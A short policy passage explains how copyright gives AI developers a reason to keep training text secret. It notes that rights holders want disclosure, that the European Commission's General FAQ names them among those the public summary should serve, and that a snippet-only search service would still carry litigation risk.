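Copyright gives developers another reason to keep the training text secret. Publishing it could infringe copyright and would give authors and publishers evidence to use in court. Rights holders see that evidence as a reason for disclosure, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists copyright holders among the people the public summary should help. A search service that showed only short extracts would avoid republishing whole works, but it would still expose the developer to lawsuits.
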